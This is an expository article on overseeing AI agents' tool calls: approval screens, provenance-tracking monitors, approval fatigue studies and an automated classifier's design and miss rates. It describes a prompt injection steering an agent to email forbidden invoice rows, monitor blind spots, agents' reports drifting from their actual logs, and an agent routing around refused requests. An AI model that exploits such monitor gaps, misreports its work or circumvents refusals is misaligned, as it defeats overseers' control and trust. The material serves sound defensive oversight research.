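If wrong payments did no harm, a single check at the end would be the quickest schedule. Checking both steps becomes better than that once the harm from a wrong payment is equivalent to more than 2.2 minutes. A single check just before the payment is better than either. It takes no longer than the final check, provided the agent can rewrite the calls as quickly as it could redo the refunds, and it catches errors before they do any harm. For an irreversible step, checking before the call therefore matters more than the number of checks.

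Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model's costs, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is. Magentic-UI already combines plan review with such checks. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before every action labelled always irreversible, has a model judge those labelled possibly irreversible, and runs the rest immediately. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview or approval for high-impact actions, and accepts a log and a later check for low-risk browsing.

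The zero in the table again assumes that the employee finds every error. If the employee misses half of the wrong proposals, a wrong payment goes out about 21% of the time, which adds an average of 4.2 minutes. The shop can limit the damage by splitting up the irreversible step. If the recall affects 300 customers, the agent could pay ten first and then wait while an employee compares those payments with the original orders. A wrong product number or misplaced decimal point would then affect ten customers before anyone had another chance to notice it.

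## What the person approving a call needs to see

A check just before an irreversible call helps only if the reviewer can see what is wrong, and sometimes the call itself looks fine. Suppose the shop has its agent reconcile supplier invoices and tells it to send the outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows a prompt injection in one supplier's note and copies the individual invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to email `report.csv` to the auditor.

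The shop lets the agent send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. An employee who sees only this call has no reason to refuse it, but approving it would send what the shop had ruled out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to define a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the call to earlier steps. A local violation, such as an email to a forbidden address, is visible in the call's arguments.

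Reading the request more closely wouldn't help the employee. In the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 31.8% of respondents said they check the file named in a request, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. The file, command and title would all look right here. A daily total can catch several small refunds that add up, but a permission policy can catch the invoice rows only if it tracks where the file's contents came from.

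### Tracking what a file was made from

Hossain and colleagues' answer is the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen backed by a monitor that records every tool call. The monitor stores the actual arguments, the files involved and the observed effects, and never relies on the agent's account of what it did. For the invoices, a simplified record could look like this:

```
E01  read    invoices.xlsx
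E02  read    supplier_note.txt
E03  select  individual rows from invoices.xlsx
E04  write   report.csv, using the rows from E03
E05  send    report.csv to the auditor      (waiting for approval)
```

From these events the monitor builds a graph. Its links show which item the agent derived or copied from which, and who gained access to what. If L(x) is the set of sources behind an item x, a file that the agent writes from k inputs inherits all of their sources:

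L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)

If the agent had first copied the rows into a second file and built `report.csv` from that, `invoices.xlsx` would still be a source of the report. The rule is deliberately cautious and keeps a source even if none of its content reached the new file. A file of legitimate totals would also have the invoices as a source, so the monitor can't block every file that has them as a source. It has to check how the agent derived the file and who would receive it.

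Before a consequential call runs, the monitor works out the call's combined effect and compares it with the user's instructions. The result is "allowed", "violation" or, if the record of the relevant steps is incomplete, "unknown".

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, ConLeash, for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. It can track confidential data through compression, so an agent that puts a confidential file into an archive still can't email the archive. Sixteen people wrote 48 restrictions in their own words, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to translate into rules.

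In a larger test with recorded tool calls, ConLeash failed to block 15 of 356 steps that broke a restriction. Its rule language couldn't express some restrictions. For example, it couldn't enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to meetings because it couldn't distinguish internal from external email addresses. A language model also classifies each call before ordinary code applies the rules, so a wrong classification can lead to a wrong decision.

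### Four approval screens

To find out what reviewers need to see on the screen, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screen designs. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests came from workflows of up to 12 steps in email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

The plain prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second design added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original instructions and a complete log in time order. The ledger contained the same facts as the third design but highlighted the relevant events and put a statement of their combined effect above the buttons. For the invoices, the reviewer reads in this statement that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the auditor. The reviewer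 must still judge whether that breaks the instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

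Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have had no effect on unsafe approvals. The evidence that it saved time is a little stronger, because the interval around the 5.4-second difference just excludes zero.

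The ledger also did not help with some of the requests it was meant for. When a violation depended on how several steps connected, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress such a chain too much.

Needless refusals matter more than the table suggests, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, while few requests in ordinary work are. Suppose a shop holds 1,000 calls for approval and 10 of them are unsafe. At the study's rates, reviewers with the plain prompt would approve five or six of the unsafe calls and refuse about 82 legitimate ones. With the ledger, they would approve two or three unsafe calls and refuse about 140 legitimate ones, and the reviews would take almost five hours longer. Refusing about 19 more legitimate calls for each additional unsafe call stopped may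 be worth it for confidential data, but hardly for €40 refunds. The rates would probably change in ordinary work, since people who rarely see an unsafe request may stop looking for one.

### The same record as an automatic gate

The statements in this study were all correct. In real use, the monitor has to find the connection by itself, and the reviewer isn't shown any violation it misses. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, without people, on two small open models. They ran 24 attack scenarios and 24 matching harmless tasks five times with each model. Software approved every call in one setting and, in the other, blocked any call that the monitor marked as a violation or unknown.

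| Out of 120 runs each | Llama-3.1-8B, no gate | Llama-3.1-8B, gate | Qwen3-8B, no gate | Qwen3-8B, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that caused an unsafe effect | 52 | 6 | 58 | 7 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 104 | 100 | 110 | 106 |

The gate prevented most of the unsafe effects, but each model completed four fewer harmless tasks with it. The attacks were scripted and the monitor could fully observe the tools, so results would probably be worse in a real deployment.

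Another test measured how much the monitor depends on its parts and on complete event records. The complete monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It detected 48 without the links between files and only 16 without any memory of earlier steps. When the researchers removed some of the event records, it detected 51. The gate then also blocked many harmless calls as unknown, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%. A shop whose agent uses tools on other companies' servers may well have gaps in its event records, because its own software can't record everything that happens there.

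### Activity records and false confidence

A good record of what an agent did can also make people overconfident, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found when they tested their redesigned display in the last of three studies with 12 people each. In the first study, the errors that went uncorrected were often small. In six of the runs, the agent couldn't find an aquarium's youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

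The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks, which were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong or lacked support, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. This is only a rough comparison because the tasks differed between designs. But a flowchart shows little besides the agent's process, and people often said they accepted a wrong answer because that process seemed reasonable, which fits the flowchart's low score.

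For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the ordinary activity record. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a mark opened the relevant part of the record. Each participant judged four results with the ordinary record and four with the one that included the checklist, and half the results were wrong.

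| | Ordinary record | Redesigned record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong results accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The counts in the table follow from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. People made two more correct judgments with the new record because they no longer rejected results that were right.

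People using the ordinary record were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a correct one, so their doubt was a useful warning. That difference disappeared with the redesigned record. The study is small, and the increase in misplaced confidence is barely distinguishable from chance.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed, although they didn't test a version without them. They had assigned the marks by hand, based on the agent's account, so participants saw a green check mark next to any requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting.

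Confidence was an equally poor guide in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants left 43 of 71 hidden defects unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A team therefore can't use reviewers' stated confidence to decide which approvals need a second look. Time spent may be a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

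Better displays help people who already know what they are looking for. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, asked 20 people multiple-choice questions about recorded runs of a coding agent, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. With a diagram of the run, they answered 95% correctly in an average of 44 seconds. With ordinary logs, they answered 76% correctly in about 100 seconds. But anyone asked where a run failed knows that something went wrong, and a person approving a call has no such hint.

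### Rules for an approval screen

Hossain and colleagues built the ledger on a few principles. The screen should repeat the user's own restriction, show the exact call, state the combined effect, link that statement to evidence, and show missing evidence as missing. For the invoice email, such a screen could look like this, with two additions at the bottom:

```
Your instruction   "Send the auditor summary totals only."

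Waiting to run     send_email
                   to:          the auditor
                   attachment:  report.csv

Combined effect    report.csv contains individual invoice rows.
                   This email would give them to the auditor.  [E03] [E04]

Not recorded       report.csv changed again after E04.
                   There is no record of how.

Undo               Not possible after sending

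[Send]   [Don't send this email]   [Don't send invoice rows at all]
```

The user study can't isolate the effect of repeating the instruction, because the same screen also introduced the log. But in the test of the monitor, withholding the user's instructions reduced the number of cumulative violations it detected from 69 to 30 out of 80, and increased its false alarms from 5 to 15 on 120 harmless calls. An employee who doesn't know the instruction would presumably have similar trouble. The screen should quote the instruction word for word, since a model's paraphrase could turn "summary totals only" into "a summary".

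Showing the exact arguments is the easiest improvement. The group that saw them approved 43.3% of unsafe requests, compared with 55.0% without them, and took about seven seconds longer per decision. Seeing the arguments can reveal a wrong address or amount, but not the problem with `report.csv`. The screen has to take the arguments from the paused call itself, and the approval has to apply only to those arguments.

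The case for stating the combined effect is weaker than the raw percentages suggest, because the interval is wide and there was no improvement on long chains. Hossain and colleagues propose a compact diagram for those chains. Yan and colleagues' results are encouraging for diagrams, but the flowchart did worst in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison. A flowchart of everything the agent did mostly shows that its procedure was sensible. A diagram that follows the invoice rows from their source to the auditor might work better, but none of these studies tested one.

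A call's stated effect can also be wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers may trust a confident but incorrect statement, and they recommend testing whether people catch one. The statement therefore needs to link to evidence, which has to come from recorded events rather than the agent's own report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their logs in 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. A report referred to about one call in eleven. A model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even when it just had to name the types of action.

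These figures don't mean that the reports were false, since any summary leaves things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion about false claims because their automatic check disagreed too often with a human reader. But they found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work it had done. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary could miss the departures that most need attention. Yan and colleagues found that 12 experienced users of coding agents also doubted agent-written summaries and preferred to see the actions themselves.

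Giving people links to evidence doesn't ensure that they check it. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, some participants didn't open all the screenshots, and others accepted a wrong answer partly because supporting evidence was displayed. The most important fact should therefore be in the statement itself, so that a reviewer who opens nothing still sees it. Of the practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% wanted permanent logs and 45.8% wanted to see what the agent had accessed, yet 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

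Participants also asked to see what evidence was missing. One ranked the checklist first because it was the only summary that showed what the agent had failed to find. But question marks in the redesigned record didn't reduce how many wrong results people accepted. Those marks depended on the agent's account, so a price the agent had guessed could appear as a requirement it had met. The monitor instead reports a gap when its own record is incomplete. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a person, with an explanation of what is missing, instead of blocking them. This could allow some of the harmless tasks the gate stopped, but they haven't measured how well people would decide.

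The two additions at the bottom of the screen follow recommendations in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Its interviewees judged an action partly by whether they could reverse it, so the paper recommends showing whether and how the action can be undone. It also recommends distinguishing a refusal of one call from a refusal of the whole approach. After one interviewee refused several requests from the coding agent Codex, it stopped asking and continued in another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If the employee refuses only the email with `report.csv`, the agent might paste the same rows into the body of the next email.

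ConLeash gives reviewers a similar choice when they approve a call, such as letting the agent send files from one folder to one recipient without allowing every future email. In Li and colleagues' study, 15 of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash to ordinary prompts, and their median rating for how well informed they felt was 5 out of 5, compared with 4 for ordinary prompts. The higher rating doesn't show that they made better decisions, since people using the redesigned activity record also felt surer but accepted just as many wrong results.

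## How carefully people review frequent approval requests

People pay less attention when they face many similar approval requests, which is called approval fatigue. An employee who has approved 200 correct refunds in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too, and may click "approve" without looking at the order number, even if the screen shows it clearly.

Long before agents existed, researchers studied how people respond to browser warnings and phone permission requests. People notice a warning less the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Studies of Android phones found that users gave little attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. *Let the Agent Do It?* connects this research to coding agents and quotes an interviewee who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". An agent's requests can also be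 harder to judge than a phone's. A phone app asks for access to something familiar, such as the contacts, but an agent may ask to run a command it has just written, and the person has to work out what the command does and whether the task calls for it.

### What approval rates can show

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which ask permission to run commands and edit files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that they accepted 97%. People may have become less careful by August, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the most cautious users may have changed how they work.

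A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests should be approved. Suppose two employees at a shop each review 1,000 refunds, 10 of which are wrong. The first refuses all 10, along with 20 correct refunds that looked odd. The second refuses 1 wrong refund and 29 correct ones. Both approve 97% of the refunds, but the second approves 9 wrong ones and the first approves none. The shop can't tell the two employees apart unless it knows which refunds were wrong.

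Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But approving a plan is different from approving a single command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to sort the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A plan is mostly about what to do, and someone who rejects it may just want the agent to do something else. Single commands mostly concern how to do the work, which people tend to leave to the agent.

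People's reasons for stepping in follow the same pattern. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents; 65% said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The 39% therefore can't be used to estimate how many dangerous commands people would catch if they read them as closely as plans.

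Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts had become a nuisance. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 97% covers only the prompts people still received, so it excludes much of the unreviewed work.

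### One dangerous command per session

In the study it published in August, Anthropic measured whether people catch dangerous commands by showing them one they should refuse. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. They worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

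The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate model that approves or refuses tool calls in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

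| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the automated reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person raises the total by just over half a percentage point. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, but would have caught about 16 (13.6%) if the two had made unrelated mistakes. Some of the commands were probably hard for both to recognise, so a person who reviews everything is a poor backup for the software.

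People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although people who click through quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even early in a session about five people in six approved the dangerous command. They may have expected every prompt to be routine from the start, or may not have understood the command.

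These rates matter for the shop's permission policy. Its €50 limit for reviewing refunds was based on the assumption that the employee catches half of the wrong ones. If the employee catches fewer and everything else stays the same, each review saves less, and only larger refunds are worth reviewing.

| Wrong refunds that the employee catches | Refund above which a review pays for itself |
|---|---|
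| 50% | €50 |
| 17% | €147 |
| 13.6% | €184 |
| 5% | €500 |

The lower rates come from coding commands, and a wrong refund amount may be easier to see than a dangerous command. The shop therefore needs to measure how carefully its own employees review refunds before it changes the limit. But a policy that sends an employee so many refunds that attention drops to 5% would waste most of the money spent on reviews.

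### How far the result applies

The testers had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects and a command that wiped the test environment would have done them no harm. Some may reasonably have assumed that whoever built the environment had made it safe. Developers whose machines held years of their own work might read the requests more closely. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should, if anything, have made them more careful.

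Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't separate differences between people from luck. Perhaps about one tester in seven reads every prompt and would catch nearly every such command, or perhaps every tester catches about one in seven. A team should identify its careful reviewers in the first case and change the review work in the second.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the software blocked in these sessions. The company has a commercial reason to replace the approval prompts. It published the study in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default on several of its plans, and it sells models that can work for hours when nobody has to approve their commands. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but another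 group should test whether the gap between 13.6% and 89.0% holds, ideally with developers working on their own code.

Anthropic offers some evidence from real work, where people have something to lose. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was about as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own setting and may have based that choice on the task. Because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, they would also shift if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions under one setting than under the other.

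The developer Simon Willison was partly persuaded. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he noted that the reviewer would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would make both kinds of reviewer less important.

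In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. In August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the study, which measured how people handle one prompt among dozens and didn't test how an engineer examines a single database change.

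### What developers say about their own reviewing

People describe themselves as more careful than the experiment suggests. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

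In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of the developers said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or connected tools. These figures don't measure mistakes, because approving without close review is sometimes sensible, for instance in a sandbox.

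Most developers who check an agent's code carefully don't check its actions as carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Careful code review doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or send a password elsewhere without leaving any trace in the finished code.

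Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also said they approved six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than other developers did. The reasons can't be determined from the survey, and its participants weren't a representative sample. But the results give companies little reason to expect security training to fix the problem.

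Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes, were less likely to carelessly approve four of the more dangerous kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. This may be because diffs give people something specific to look for, or because careful people are more likely to open them.

### Checks that could not have found the mistake

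Attention alone isn't enough to ensure that people fix defects in an agent's work. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants did more than run the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks where the agent's code had a hidden defect, but they fixed only 28 of the defects.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Running the supplied example again might not reveal it, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't. Participants had to think of the refund test or read the code closely enough to see the problem.

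Dissanayake and colleagues traced where people went wrong across all 71 tasks. In 23 tasks, people ran only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In another 5, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In 35, they produced evidence of the actual defect, but they misread it in 5 of those and recognised the defect without fixing it in 4 more. Only 6 tasks involved no checking at all.

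An employee reviewing refunds could fail in the same way by checking only that the amount matches the order total. That check takes effort and looks responsible, but the employee would still approve every full refund on the wrong order. The shop would do better to tell the employee which mistake to look for.

### Do experienced users watch instead of approving?

A user who stops approving individual calls may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's February analysis of Claude Code found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (the work the agent does after one message) among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

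Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, and says that people should instead be able to intervene when it matters.

The figures fit this interpretation but don't establish it. Users have more opportunities to interrupt an agent that no longer stops for approval, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. When Anthropic sorted interruptions by cause, only 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder interpreted the same data less favorably, concluding that experienced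 users don't intervene much more often.

The increase is also small compared with the number of actions that nobody approves. Claude Code took about ten actions per message on average between October 2025 and April 2026, so an interruption in 9% of turns is roughly one interruption per hundred actions. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom approved actions without close review more often and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

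Interrupting an agent works best when its mistakes take time to do damage. If a coding agent starts to rewrite the wrong file, its user can stop it and restore the old version. But a support agent can issue a refund within a second, so an employee watching its activity will usually notice a wrong payment too late to stop it, though they may prevent another.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

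Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", an effect more lasting than the loss of attention during a day's work discussed above.

1. To judge an agent's action, a person needs to understand the task, follow what the agent has done so far, and foresee what the action will cause.
2. People keep these abilities by doing the work. When the agent does it, they practise less, and newcomers may never learn it.
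3. The agent is usually right, so its overseers seldom have to intervene and gradually lose track of what it is doing.
4. The cases that still need a person are the rare and difficult ones, for which that person is now least prepared.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add an effect specific to trained models. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals can teach a model to write confident requests that are easy to skim, and users then review those even less carefully.

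A shop can create a simpler version of this loop without training a model, by saving approved refunds as examples of correct behaviour and testing new prompts against them. If the employee catches 13.6% of wrong refunds, the other 86.4% are saved as correct. An improved prompt that asked the customer which order they meant would then be marked wrong on those cases.

Skill matters for catching mistakes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study of 36 programmers, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. There is weaker evidence that supervising agents reduces that skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings such as lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing essays is quite different from approving tool calls. Among the 36 programmers, those with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at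 fixing the defects, although a study this small could miss a moderate effect. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it shows a loss of attention rather than ability.

One objection is that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because a tired reviewer may not read them and wrong ones can mislead.

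### Fewer requests and planted mistakes

If frequent requests wear people out, the obvious remedy is to ask less often and only about calls that matter. Mitchell and colleagues, who treat a reviewer's attention as scarce, recommend letting the agent act alone within set limits, having software check whatever needs no judgment, and grouping related actions into one review. Developers seem to want something similar. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

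There is some reason to think this would restore attention, since people say they read risky requests more closely and they caught more dangerous commands early in a session. The share of requests that are unsafe may matter as much as the total number of requests. In the study of approval screens, half the requests were unsafe, and people with the plainest screen refused 45% of the unsafe ones. In Anthropic's study, only one prompt per session was dangerous, and people refused it 13.6% of the time. The two studies used different tasks and different people, so the gap can't all be attributed to rarity.

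Reducing the number of requests may not be enough, though. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on 10 requests blocked slightly fewer of the extra actions than people who decided on 18. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even when they had seen few prompts. Reducing requests is meant to leave people with a few consequential ones during ordinary work, but no experiment described here measured what people catch in that situation.

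A shop can measure how carefully an employee reviews requests by planting mistakes, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. The approval gate occasionally shows the employee a deliberately wrong refund, records the decision, and discards the call whatever the employee chose. If the employee misses too many, the shop can arrange a break, a change of duties or more training. The shop needs a fair number of canaries for a useful estimate. If an employee catches 9 out of 20, the measured catch rate is 45%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 68%.

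Planted mistakes may also keep people alert, though perhaps only briefly. When a hidden defect immediately followed a task the agent had visibly failed, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the effect is uncertain. After seeing how their earlier solutions had done, participants also fixed 51.4% of the hidden defects in the second half of the study, up from 27.8% in the first. Practice may explain part of that gain, but the result supports telling employees promptly which planted refunds they missed.

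Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working just to score well on them. Employees who know that planted refunds always contain a wrong order number will check order numbers and little else. The shop should therefore vary the mistakes, base them on wrong refunds it has paid, and keep the results out of performance reviews. It should also stop rewarding speed, since an employee who must clear 120 refunds an hour has only 30 seconds for each.

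## Automated reviewers that decide routine approvals

People who review an agent's commands catch fewer dangerous ones as a session goes on, but in Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have offered automated reviewers since spring 2026. These reviewers approve most routine actions without asking anyone, but they also make mistakes that the user may never see.

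### How auto mode decides on a call

Claude Code's reviewer belongs to a setting called auto mode. In the design that Anthropic published in March, a proposed call goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules come first. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately. So do calls that the user has already allowed with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter.
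2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because developers can inspect and reverse them later.
3. Every other call goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block it. Its first stage gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage lets the call through, the call runs. Otherwise, a second stage takes the same input, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.
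5. If the second stage blocks the call, the agent receives the refusal and the reason, and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block.
6. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

Some users had set broad rules, such as allowing every Python command, to avoid constant prompts. Auto mode suspends these rules because they would let Python commands, which can do almost anything, run without review by the classifier.

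The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, including mass deletion, sending internal data to outsiders and skipping a required review. The classifier must judge an action by its effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the contents of the script count. It must also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this because the job could belong to someone else. A support agent that assumes "my last order" means A-102 makes the same kind of guess.

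### What the reviewer receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software removes the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent could write "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", which might lead the classifier to approve an unsafe call. The software also removes the results of tool calls, since a prompt injection usually arrives in a web page or file that the agent reads. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

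Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs for the classifier. The classifier did worse on a set of real overreaching actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic thinks the shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame its own actions. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

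Leaving out the results also removes useful facts. If the shop used this design, its reviewer would receive "refund my last order" and `issue_refund(A-102, 250)`, but not the list from `find_orders`. It couldn't tell that two orders fit the request, or even that A-102 exists. Anthropic accepts this drawback in return for protection against prompt injection.

Later versions use ordinary software to restore a few facts to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. Operators can also attach notes to a tool's result. The shop's code could add "two orders match" without passing on a customer's note that might contain an attack.

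### Fewer false alarms and more misses

Anthropic measured each stage on three sets of calls. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a reviewer blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
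| 52 real overreaching actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the 10,000 real calls, the second stage reduces needless blocks from about 850 to 40. It releases about 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage flagged, but also about 11% of the dangerous ones.

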